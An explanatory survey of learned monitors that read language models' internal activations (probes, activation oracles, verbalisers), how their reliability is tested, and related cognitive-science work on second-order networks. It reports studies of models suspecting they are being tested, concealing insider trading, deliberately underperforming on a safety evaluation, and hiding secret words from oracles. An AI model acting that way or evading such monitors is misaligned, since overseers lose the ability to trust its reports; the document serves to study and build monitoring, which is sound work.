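# The reliability of learned monitors of neural networks' internal states

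## What an internal monitor is and what it means for one to be reliable

A learned internal monitor is a trained component that takes in the internal states of a neural network and reports on what they encode. Researchers build such monitors mostly for large language models, because much of what these models compute never appears in their output. A monitor might score how likely it is that a model is lying, answer a question about what the model has inferred about its user, or describe an internal state in a paragraph. The monitor is itself trained on data, so it can make mistakes. These mistakes are hard to catch because researchers usually have no independent knowledge of the internal state to check the report against.

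### Activations, layers and positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes an activation, which is a list of typically thousands of numbers. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the company's model Claude completes with "8". If each of the eleven words is one token and the model has forty layers, the prompt produces 440 activations.

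An activation's position matters because, in models of this type, an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. The activation at "is" can single out a spider, but the one at "animal" cannot because "spins webs" comes later. The layer matters because the model works in stages. Anthropic's researchers used a technique that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to produce later. "Spider" appeared in these lists partway through the layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

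### The monitor and its report

In every case, the monitored model processes some input, an engineer copies activations from chosen layers and positions, and the monitor takes those activations as input and returns a report. The choice of activations varies. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, read one activation at a time, from a layer about two thirds of the way up. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, combined the activations from a whole passage, reasoning that no single position keeps all of the signal.

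A probe is a small classifier that returns a score for one property, such as 0.8 for "this statement is false". An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations placed in its prompt. For example, an engineer might insert three activations from a film review and ask whether the sentiment is positive. An activation verbaliser is a language model that describes activations without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied theirs to the line break after a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit. The monitored model then ended the second line with "rabbit". Some systems mix these forms. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one called StateWitness, which turns a question about deception into a score by measuring the margin between two forced choices.

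All of these monitors are separate from the monitored model, even when they began as copies of it. The alternative is to ask the model about its own state. But models learn from text full of people describing their thoughts, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that they may make up claims about their mental states without any internal examination. In a related distinction from cognitive science, Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, separate a brain's representations of the world from its representations of those representations, for instance of how noisy they are. Second-order networks implement a version of this idea.

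### Why anyone reads activations

A model's output may omit what its activations encode. Sarfati and colleagues studied a language model that forecasts news events and writes out its reasoning before each forecast. They removed influential articles from its prompt. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not. The size of the change in behaviour had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the change in the reasoning and 0.57 with the response of probes on the model's activations. The reasoning was still of some use, since the model concealed the influence of fabricated evidence planted by the researchers only 2.9% of the time.

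Reliability matters more in safety testing, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbaliser descriptions indicated such a suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, though Claude never voiced it in that test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a common set of programming problems, and under 1% on ordinary conversations. These percentages come from a monitor, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's belief directly. They therefore checked whether the measure changed as expected, and it fell when they rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic.

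The need for internal monitors is probably growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Present, extractable, used, reported

Four facts are easy to confuse: information is present in an activation, a classifier can extract it, the model uses it, and the monitor reports it. Each can be true without the next, as a hypothetical case shows. A pharmacy runs a language model that answers questions about painkillers, and an auditor wants to know whether the model's activations reveal that a customer is under eighteen.

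Suppose first that the only clue is the customer number at the top of each message, and that the pharmacy gives minors numbers whose digits have an odd sum. The activations differ from one number to the next, so they contain the information. A simple classifier will still miss it, because changing any digit by one flips the answer, and no weighted sum of the digits follows that pattern.

Presence is a very weak condition. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard language model, with randomly initialised weights and ordinary training, two different prompts almost surely lead to different final activations at the last token. This means that the weight settings that produce a collision form a set of measure zero, and training does not move a model into that set. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons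 on six models. Anything that follows from the prompt, including the digit total, is therefore present in that one activation, but it may be hard to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues recover prompts exactly by trying each possible token at each position until the activation matches, but this requires the activations at every position. They leave efficient recovery from the last one alone to future work.

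Now suppose young customers also mention homework and parents, and a classifier picks them out nine times in ten, so the information is extractable. The model still recommends the same dose to everyone, and no reply changes when an engineer deletes the pattern the classifier relies on, so the model does not use this information.

In real networks, probes can detect information that the network barely uses. The models in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) learned to process sequences of balanced brackets, and probes could read how deeply each bracket was nested, even on inputs unlike the training data. Removing the part of the activation that the probes read had almost no effect on behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for a probe that separates true from false statements. The features that best matched the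 probe's weights were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's answers. Probes can also miss information that a network uses, so a failed probe does not prove that the network ignores something. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations.

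Whether a model uses an internal state also depends on the task, so a claim that it "uses" the state is incomplete without the task. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for an author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

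In the last version of the pharmacy case, the company retrains its model to recommend a lower dose to minors. Swapping the "minor" pattern for the "adult" one now raises the dose in the reply, which shows that the model uses this information. But the auditor's monitor was trained mostly on activations from adults' messages, and it returns "a customer asking about headache tablets". This description is true but omits that the customer is a minor, which determined the dose.

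Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) show in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that a monitor can fail to report information it has taken in. They trained copies of an open model to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without giving it away. An oracle trained on the original model's activations named the secret word in 94% of cases, but one trained on the activations of the secret-keeping model itself did so in only 35%. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret reached 71%, so most of the loss was specific to the word being hidden. A probe on the activations of the oracle trained on the secret-keeping model could still identify the word far above chance, which places the failure between the oracle's internal state and its answer. These figures come from the condition with the clearest results. When the models were trained to refuse outright, every oracle did worse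 and the differences between oracles shrank. The experiments also cover only one base model and five words.

### What reliability demands

A reliable monitor has to meet four demands, each of which an experimenter can test: accuracy, calibration, faithfulness, and holding up on new inputs.

Accuracy is how well the monitor's report agrees with the ground truth, which is independent knowledge of the internal state. For a monitor that returns scores, accuracy depends on the threshold the user sets for flagging a case. Suppose the pharmacy's monitor scores ten messages for "the model represents this customer as a minor", and the auditor knows the right answers. The four positive cases score 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40. The six negative cases score 0.75, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The true positive rate is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is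 the share of negative cases that it flags.

| Flag every score above | True positive rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.78 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| 0.60 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

Lowering the threshold catches more minors but also raises more false alarms. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Four positives and six negatives make 24 pairs. The positives at 0.95 and 0.80 each beat all six negatives, the one at 0.70 beats five, and the one at 0.40 beats four. The positive scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

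A monitor is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the messages that score 0.7 should be positive. AUROC does not measure calibration because, as Sarfati and colleagues explain, it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example leaves all 24 comparisons unchanged but lowers the average score from 0.475 to about 0.24, while four in ten cases are still positive. Conversely, a monitor that gave every message 0.4 would match the overall frequency exactly but could not tell one message from another. Written reports often give no confidence. Torrielli (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal for any of the four oracles tested.

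Faithfulness is the degree to which the internal state, rather than some other source, determines the report. A monitor that answers "minor" whenever a message mentions acne could be accurate and well calibrated on the pharmacy's test set without reading anything the model inferred from the message. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) cites earlier work showing that many tests of written reports can be solved without access to the monitored model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues grant that a language model given the full input text would probably score well on all of their quantitative evaluations. A monitor that relies only on the text fails when the model's internal state differs from what the text would lead a reader to expect, which is when the monitor is most needed.

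Part of the remedy is to require more from a readout than a correct answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) examines models' answers to questions about cause and effect. It counts a hidden state as encoding the right answer only if a linear readout recovers that answer, the same readout gives the opposite answer when a minimal change to the question reverses the causal direction, and sham or random readouts do no better than chance.

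Holding up on new inputs means that the other three properties still hold outside the conditions in which the developers trained and tested the monitor. Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to this, because they can vary widely on what looks like the same task. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether oracles could name a secret word that a model would hint at but never state. The oracle had never seen activations from a model with such extra training, and it succeeded 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal states. Bersia and Gaintseva got their 94% on a similar game, with an oracle built by the same method. But they used a different base model, other prompts and fewer words, and their secret-keeping models were trained only on the game, whereas 90% of the training data in the earlier study was ordinary chat.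 Such narrow training may well leave a stronger trace in the activations. Anyone who plans to rely on a monitor for a new model would do better to measure its accuracy on that model than to assume that either figure applies.

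## Second-order networks in cognitive science

A second-order network takes the states of another network, called the first-order network, as input and estimates how well that network is performing. Cognitive scientists at the Université Libre de Bruxelles built such pairs in the 2000s to study how people come to know what they know. These second-order networks are among the simplest learned monitors, with a few hundred units at most. The experimenter knows on every trial whether the first-order network answered correctly, so the monitor's mistakes are easy to count, which is rarely true when monitoring a large language model.

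### Reading a digit network's hidden units

*Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) starts from a limitation of ordinary networks, illustrated by a network that Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986. Hinton's network completed statements about an English and an Italian family. Given "Maria" and "wife", for example, it had to produce "Roberto". Some of its hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, came to respond to a person's nationality, although nothing in the input marked it. The network could use this information only to complete statements. A second network that reads the hidden units makes the information available for other tasks.

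Cleeremans and colleagues first tried a second-order network on a network that recognised digits. The first-order network had 20 input units for the digit's shape, 5 hidden units and 10 output units, one for each digit. After each digit, they copied the five hidden values into the second-order network and trained it to reproduce the values of all 35 units. To compare the two networks, they divided each one's error by its error before training. The first-order network's relative error fell faster at first, but after 50 to 100 passes through the digits, the second-order network's was lower. At that stage, the first-order network's relative error was still around 0.40. The comparison favours the second-order network, since five of its 35 targets were its own inputs and ten more were computed directly from those inputs. Still, the hidden units evidently carried a good deal of usable information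 before the first-order network could use it to produce correct answers.

In a second simulation, the monitor had to judge the first-order network's performance. The task was based on post-decision wagering, in which a person makes a decision and then bets high or low on being right. The new first-order network had 7 inputs, one for each segment of a digit on a digital watch, and 100 hidden units. All 100 fed into a second-order network with 100 hidden units of its own and two outputs, "high" and "low". In today's terms, the second-order network was a probe with one hidden layer. Its training target was the advantageous bet, which was "high" when the first-order network had named the digit correctly and "low" when it had not.

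The bets got worse for the first 40 passes. Early on, the first-order network misidentified most digits, and the second-order network mainly bet low, which was usually right. With ten digits, a network that guesses is wrong nine times in ten, so always betting low is right equally often. As the first-order network improved, betting low became less accurate. Around the 40th pass, half the digits were correct and the bets were at chance. After that, the bets improved again. Cleeremans and colleagues suggest that the monitor had begun to search the hidden units for a way to separate right answers from wrong ones. They may be right, but they also report that the monitor shifted towards betting high as the first-order network became more accurate. A monitor that always bet high would have shown a similar recovery without using any information from the hidden units.

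### Blindsight, grammar and gambling

*Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) used second-order networks to reproduce three wagering experiments by Persaud, McLeod and Cowey. One concerned GY, a patient with blindsight. He located faint stimuli in the blind part of his visual field well above chance, without being aware of seeing them, but bet poorly on his choices.

The first-order network in this simulation learned to reproduce its input pattern at its output, and its most active output unit gave the location of the stimulus. A layer of comparator units then subtracted each output value from the corresponding input value, and the second-order network based its bet on a weighted sum of these differences. It therefore relied on the location and size of the first-order network's reproduction errors and did not read the hidden units.

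Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 such pairs of networks to locate stimuli and bet on their answers at the same time, then tested them on the familiar patterns and on noisier versions. They added noise instead of cutting the connection between the two networks because a cut would obviously have made the bets bad while the answers stayed good.

In the second experiment, people memorised letter strings such as "TSXVPP" without knowing that an artificial grammar had produced them. They could later sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical, but again bet poorly. The researchers wanted a monitor that worked on material it had never seen, so they first trained the second-order network on random patterns, half of which the first-order network was also learning. They then reset the first-order network, froze the second-order one and started the grammar task. They trained one set of 15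 networks briefly, to imitate people who had picked up the grammar without noticing, and another set for longer, to imitate people who knew the rules.

The first two columns of figures below come from Pasquali and colleagues' results, and the last two follow from them by division.

| Condition | Right answers | Advantageous bets | High bets after right answers | High bets after wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
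| Blindsight networks, clear stimuli | 80% | 66% | 63% | 23% |
| Blindsight networks, noisy stimuli | 78.5% | 48.5% | 37% | 9% |
| Patient GY, strong stimuli | 90% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Patient GY, weak stimuli | 74% | 32% | 16% | 23% |
| Grammar networks, long training | 98% | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| Grammar networks, short training | 72% | 56% | 51% | 30% |

The blindsight networks were almost as accurate with noisy stimuli as with clear ones, but their bets fell to chance level. A network can therefore perform well while its monitor performs poorly, even when the monitor is intact and connected.

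However, the share of advantageous bets depends on both sensitivity, which is how well the bets distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the criterion, which is how much evidence a high bet requires. Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012), in *Higher order thoughts in action*, separated the two by reanalysing the networks with signal detection theory. They found that noise had left sensitivity intact and made the criterion very cautious. The table fits this reading, since high bets became rarer after both right and wrong answers but remained about four times as common after right ones. The difference matters for anyone building a monitor because a new threshold can correct a cautious criterion but cannot restore lost sensitivity.

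GY's bets on weak stimuli look different, since he bet high slightly more often when he was wrong. Timmermans and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and point to later work by Overgaard and colleagues, in which patients who answered on a graded scale, rather than choosing between two bets, showed preserved sensitivity and a cautious criterion.

Beating chance is also too weak a test for these bets. In all four network conditions, a monitor that always bet high would have placed more advantageous bets than the trained one. After long grammar training, always betting high would have scored 98%, compared with the trained monitor's 65%.

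Timmermans and colleagues also retested the grammar networks after every block of training. Although the second-order network's weights were frozen, its sensitivity rose along with the first-order network's, but less steeply. A monitor's accuracy can therefore change because the monitored model has changed.

The third experiment used the Iowa gambling task, in which a player repeatedly picks a card from one of four decks. Some decks give modest rewards but a net gain, while others give large rewards and larger penalties. People usually start choosing the better decks long before they start betting well on their choices. If the experimenter regularly asks them what they expect each deck to pay, their bets follow their choices more closely.

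For this task the second-order network read the first-order network's hidden units directly, and both networks learned at the same time. The researchers trained two sets of 15 pairs, with a low second-order learning rate in one set and a high rate in the other. Good betting lagged behind good deck selection when the rate was low, as in the people who received no questions, but followed it closely when the rate was high. Since nothing else differed between the sets, the lag came from slow learning in the monitor. The training target was "high" if the card paid a reward and "low" if it brought a penalty. Even a good deck contains some penalties, so a low target did not always mean a poor choice.

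Monitoring can also be more accurate than performance. Timmermans and colleagues cite an experiment by Scott and colleagues in which people sorted grammar strings at chance level but judged better than chance whether they had been right. A monitor that only passed on the strength of the signal behind the decision could not do this. Timmermans and colleagues suggest that a comparator could, because it can use the whole pattern of errors, while the first-order network adjusts itself using only their total.

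### Confidence as an inference about one's own decision

In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) explain mathematically how confidence can diverge from performance in either direction. They treat confidence as an inference people make about their own decisions, as they might about someone else's.

Suppose that a stimulus moves right (d = 1) or left (d = −1). The observer's brain receives a noisy sample of the motion, X_act, and the observer presses "right" if it is above zero and "left" otherwise. Call this action a. Confidence draws on a second noisy sample, X_conf. Each sample has its own amount of noise, σ_act or σ_conf, and the two have a correlation ρ. Confidence is the probability that the action matches the true direction, given the second sample and the action itself. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each direction:

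P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d)

The first factor is the evidence about the stimulus from the second sample. The second factor is the probability that this observer would press that button if the stimulus were moving in direction d.

In a simple case, both samples have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated. The observer presses "left", but X_conf is +1, which favours rightward motion by about 7.4 to 1. The button press is also evidence, because an observer with this much noise presses "left" 84% of the time when the motion is leftward and 16% of the time when it is rightward. The press therefore favours leftward motion by about 5.3 to 1. Combining the sample and the press gives odds of about 1.4 to 1 for rightward motion, so confidence in "left" is 0.42. If X_conf had been +2, confidence would have been 0.09.

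In the model, the observer detects an error when its confidence falls below 0.5, which means it believes its answer was probably wrong. People often detect their own errors within moments of pressing the wrong button. The observer cannot detect errors if a single sample drives both the decision and the confidence, because it always chooses the answer that the sample favours, so its confidence never falls below 0.5.

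The model detects the most errors when X_conf is precise. When the correlation between the samples approaches 1 and their noise levels are equal, both samples lead to the same mistakes and error detection disappears. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, raising the correlation made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones but did not change the accuracy of the decisions. With partly independent evidence, confidence could even be more sensitive than the decisions, as measured by meta-d′, which puts the two on the same scale.

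A monitor that judges whether a neural network's answer is correct can do so more accurately by using evidence that the network did not use. But the more it relies on such evidence, the less its report reflects the network's internal state. An auditor who wants to know what the network believes could therefore be misled by a monitor that judges its answers accurately.

Error detection alone does not prove that people work this way. Fleming and Daw show that a simpler model, in which evidence about the stimulus keeps arriving after the decision, also predicts it. Their second-order model makes the more distinctive prediction that acting should itself improve confidence judgements, because the action reveals something about the sample that caused it. They found support in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, who asked people whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied.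 Confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better when people gave them after deciding than before.

The model also accounts for poor calibration, because the inference requires beliefs about σ_act, σ_conf and ρ, which may be wrong. Fleming and Daw held the true values fixed and varied only the beliefs, which produced various patterns of over- and underconfidence. A monitor with good evidence can thus still report the wrong confidence if its estimate of that evidence's reliability is wrong.

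### Telling real signals from generated ones

A brain also has to judge where its signals come from. Neurons that normally respond to faces sometimes fire spontaneously, and activity in visual areas can reflect something remembered or expected. In *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, Michel describes a proposal by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau that the brain contains a mechanism called the discriminator, which distinguishes signals that reflect the world from those generated internally. It probably combines several cues, including how far the activity stands out from the usual noise and whether the signal changes with the person's intentions. Mental images change in this way, although people also control some of what they see by moving their eyes.

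Michel compares the discriminator's output to a pointer in a computer program, which refers to stored information by its location and doesn't copy it. If the signal for a red dot is at address 101, the output amounts to "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". The first output strongly disposes the person to believe that a red dot is there, and this disposition persists even if someone tells them otherwise.

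The idea derives from generative adversarial networks, in which a discriminator learns to tell real data from a generator's artificial data, while the generator learns to fool it. Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, uses this arrangement to explain why people feel that they see the wallpaper at the edge of their vision in detail, although the eye registers it poorly, but do not feel that they see the wallpaper behind them. In his account, the visual system can simulate only the peripheral wallpaper convincingly enough to pass as real.

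A faulty generator can produce abnormal content, and a faulty discriminator can accept it. Gershman suggests that some delusions require both faults. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and they lack the normal bodily response to familiar faces. Some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also lack this response but do not develop the delusion, perhaps because their discriminator still works. Gershman calls the psychological and neural parts of the paper "rampantly speculative", and his explanation of delusions rests on comparisons between patients rather than on a direct test.

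The mathematics of adversarial training is better established, and it sets a limit on any monitor of this kind. When the generated data match the real data exactly, even the best possible discriminator can do no better than chance at telling them apart. A discriminator's accuracy therefore depends on the generator as well as on its own training, and every improvement in the generator makes the discriminator's task harder.

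### When the higher-order state is wrong

Much of this work belongs to a debate about consciousness. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it, and that this awareness consists in a second state that represents the first. *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience* notes that the second state is normally unconscious. Cleeremans and colleagues add that the second state must be learned, and that experience arises only in a system that has learned about its own representations.

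Higher-order theories face a well-known problem because a higher-order state can misrepresent what a person is seeing. Suppose someone's visual system registers green, but the higher-order state represents them as seeing red. If they experience red, the visual state seems to contribute nothing to what the experience is like. If they experience green, the higher-order state does not determine the experience. The problem is harder when the higher-order state represents the person as seeing red but there is no visual state at all. If the person experiences red, they have a conscious experience without a conscious state, because the visual state does not exist and the higher-order state is unconscious. If they experience nothing, the higher-order state is not enough to produce experience.

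David Rosenthal, the philosopher who developed the best-known version of the theory, accepts the first answer in both cases. He holds that consciousness is a matter of how a person's mental life appears to them. Someone who seems to themselves to be seeing red has an experience of red, whether or not the visual state is there. The state they are aware of may exist only in the sense that the object of a false belief does. Critics find it hard to accept that a nonexistent state could be conscious, and the dispute depends largely on whether the theory was meant to explain a property of states or the way things seem to a person.

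In Lau's version, a pointer does not restate the content it refers to, so it cannot misrepresent green as red. It can still mark an imagined dot as real or refer to an address that holds no signal.

Rosenthal's reply does not help people who build monitors. A theory of consciousness may hold that the higher-order state determines how things seem, but whether a monitor's report is true depends on the state of the monitored model. For example, if an activation verbaliser describes a suspicion that the model does not have, the description is wrong.

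The results on wagering, lag and error detection concern monitoring, and they hold whether or not higher-order theories of consciousness are true. The evidence that people with certain features in the prefrontal cortex are better at telling whether they saw something or imagined it also holds either way. None of the simulations tests whether a second-order representation makes a state conscious, and Pasquali and colleagues state that their networks are not conscious in any sense.

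Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025), in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, argue that "a representation of a representation" is too weak a criterion for a higher-order state, since every layer of a neural network transforms the one before it. They propose that a higher-order state should represent the process that turns input into a representation. To illustrate this, they trained hundreds of small networks on images or sounds, then trained another network on their weights (the numbers fixed by training), which placed the visual and auditory networks in separate groups. Such a network can help identify what kind of data a model was trained on, but it cannot be used to tell what the model is representing at a given moment, because weights do not change from one input to the next.

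### Recent tests in machine learning

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built small artificial agents with a self-model, a module that takes in the agent's memory state, the contents of a shared workspace, the scores of its possible actions and two measures of uncertainty. Switching off the self-model left the agents' task performance largely intact, but their confidence no longer distinguished right decisions from wrong ones. Phua calls this a loss of calibration, although the measure is an AUROC, which assesses ranking. The result shows that an agent can act well without a working monitor. Switching off the self-model is also similar to the cut that Pasquali and colleagues avoided because its outcome was obvious.

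MAPS, whose designers include Pasquali and Cleeremans, is an architecture for testing whether a second-order network helps the first-order network learn. Vargas, Kastel and colleagues describe it in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). MAPS combines the comparator and betting units from 2010 with a "cascade", in which activation builds up over 50 steps.

Most of the accuracy gain on the blindsight and grammar tasks came from the cascade. On the blindsight task, average accuracy over 450 training runs was 95% for the original network and 97% for both the full system and the cascade alone. The second-order network alone reached 96%, which was not a significant improvement. On the grammar task, the original network scored 54%, the second-order network alone 57%, the cascade alone 61% and the full system 62%.

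The second-order network seems to matter more in Seaquest, a simplified Atari game. The average reward was 1.21 for the original network, 0.97 with the second-order network alone and 0.76 with the cascade in the first-order network alone. It was 6.15 with the second-order network and a cascade in both networks. These averages come from only three training runs, and the full system's results varied widely. In three of four multi-agent games, adding a second-order network without the cascade raised the average reward, in one case from 63.5 to 76.5. The best previously published system still scored higher on those three.

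All of these figures measure how well the first-order network did its task. Vargas and colleagues give no such score for the bets. In the Atari games, the target for a bet was "high" when the latest reward exceeded a running average of earlier ones, so the bets did not concern whether an action was right. Training on such a target may improve what the first-order network learns even if the bets are often wrong.

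## Training a probe to score one internal state

Most probes for language models are simpler than the second-order network that bet on digits. They have no hidden layer and just take a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, so they need very little compute to run.

Deception probes show that this method can work well but that its scores are hard to interpret. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). The tests included a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The training data contained no examples of either behavior, and no lies at all.

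### Choosing a property and labelling examples

Training a probe requires a property that somebody can label. Deception normally involves intent, which is hard to establish for a language model. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, therefore trained probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false. In most of their examples, the conversation is enough to tell whether the model believes its statement, as when it misreports the result of a tool it has just used. This definition leaves out statements that are misleading but true.

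The labels also have to separate lies from mistakes. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) kept only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. Establishing that a model is deceiving is a large problem in itself.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues labelled examples by the instruction given to the model instead of by its answer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reuses their design with 306 true facts. Each fact appears twice as the model's reply to a request for a fact, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be deceptive. The last five words of each fact are cut so that the model could still complete it truthfully or falsely. In one pair, for example, both replies read "The planet Pluto was reclassified as".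 Because the reply is the same in both versions, any difference between its activations must come from the instruction. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues cut the last five tokens instead, and argue that this forces the probe to learn the model's intention rather than the truth of the statement.

The wording of the two instructions strongly affects the probe's performance. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token choices. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC and the choice of facts for 2.5%. On a set of lies told under pressure, the standard instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while instructions about lying under pressure gave 0.697. The researchers chose the latter instructions after seeing the results, so the 0.697 is somewhat inflated,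 but the same instructions performed best in nine of ten random halves of the data.

Probes usually improve with more training examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts, and their probes were still improving when trained on nearly all of them. Real examples of a model misbehaving may be far scarcer. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that, with one to ten positive examples, probes did better when trained on all the available negative examples than on equal numbers of positives and negatives. This raised the AUROC of their best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Adding positive examples written by another language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they began to fit the style of the generated text.

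### Choosing layers and tokens

An engineer next chooses which activations to read. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained probes at each layer to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly.

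The best layer varies with the property and the data. For Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used layer 31, while Tyagi and Heimersheim used layer 50 for dishonesty. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used layer 22 to reproduce Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. Natarajan and colleagues found that the layer explained only 2.7% of the variance, but they compared just three layers, all between about half and three quarters of the way through the model. It is safest to train probes at many layers and compare them on validation data.

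In the instruction pairs, the words "honest" and "deceptive" appear in the prompt, so a probe on those tokens could succeed just by recognising the words. Bajwa and Poesio therefore use activations only from the reply. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because activations in the reply also depend on the instruction, and the method relies on that dependence.

### Fitting the weights

The usual method is logistic regression. If x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant, the probe's score is

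p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

To compute w·x, the probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds the results. It then adds b, and the function σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, suppose an activation has only three numbers, (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), the weights are (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5, adding b gives 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73.

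Training adjusts w and b to minimise

L = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training examples and y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. A score of 0.73 adds 0.31 to the total if the example is positive and 1.31 if it is negative, so confident mistakes are expensive. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples could usually separate any two groups in its training data, even groups formed at random. Casademunt and colleagues, following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, set λ to 10 and first rescaled the activations so that no number dominated merely because of its size.

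A simpler alternative, which requires no optimisation, subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and uses the difference as the weights. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on an eight-billion-parameter model, logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes conversations better, but the difference of averages was better at detecting sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

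### Combining scores across tokens

A probe scores each token in a reply, but the user usually wants one score for the whole reply. Suppose the weighted sums for a five-token reply are −2, −1, 3, −1 and −1.5, and the probe flags anything above zero. The reply is flagged if the user takes the maximum (3), but not if they take the average (−0.5) or the last token's score (−1.5). Taking the maximum helps catch a single lie in a long text. It also produces more false alarms on long honest texts, because additional tokens can raise the maximum but never lower it.

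*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns probes for Google's models, treats the average as the baseline:

score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens and xⱼ is the activation at token j. An attention probe learns how much each token should count instead of weighting them all equally. It has a second list of weights, q, and token j counts in proportion to e^(q·xⱼ).

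Researchers disagree about which method is best. Boxo and colleagues did better with the last token than by combining tokens, whereas Bajwa and Poesio note that attention and averaging were among the best methods for high-stakes conversations. Fitting a probe one way and scoring it another is risky. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), weights fitted at the last token did worse in every comparison when the researchers applied them to all tokens and took the maximum. Activations at other positions can have different averages and spreads, so weights fitted at one position may not suit the rest. The experiment does not show how well the maximum would work with weights fitted on all tokens.

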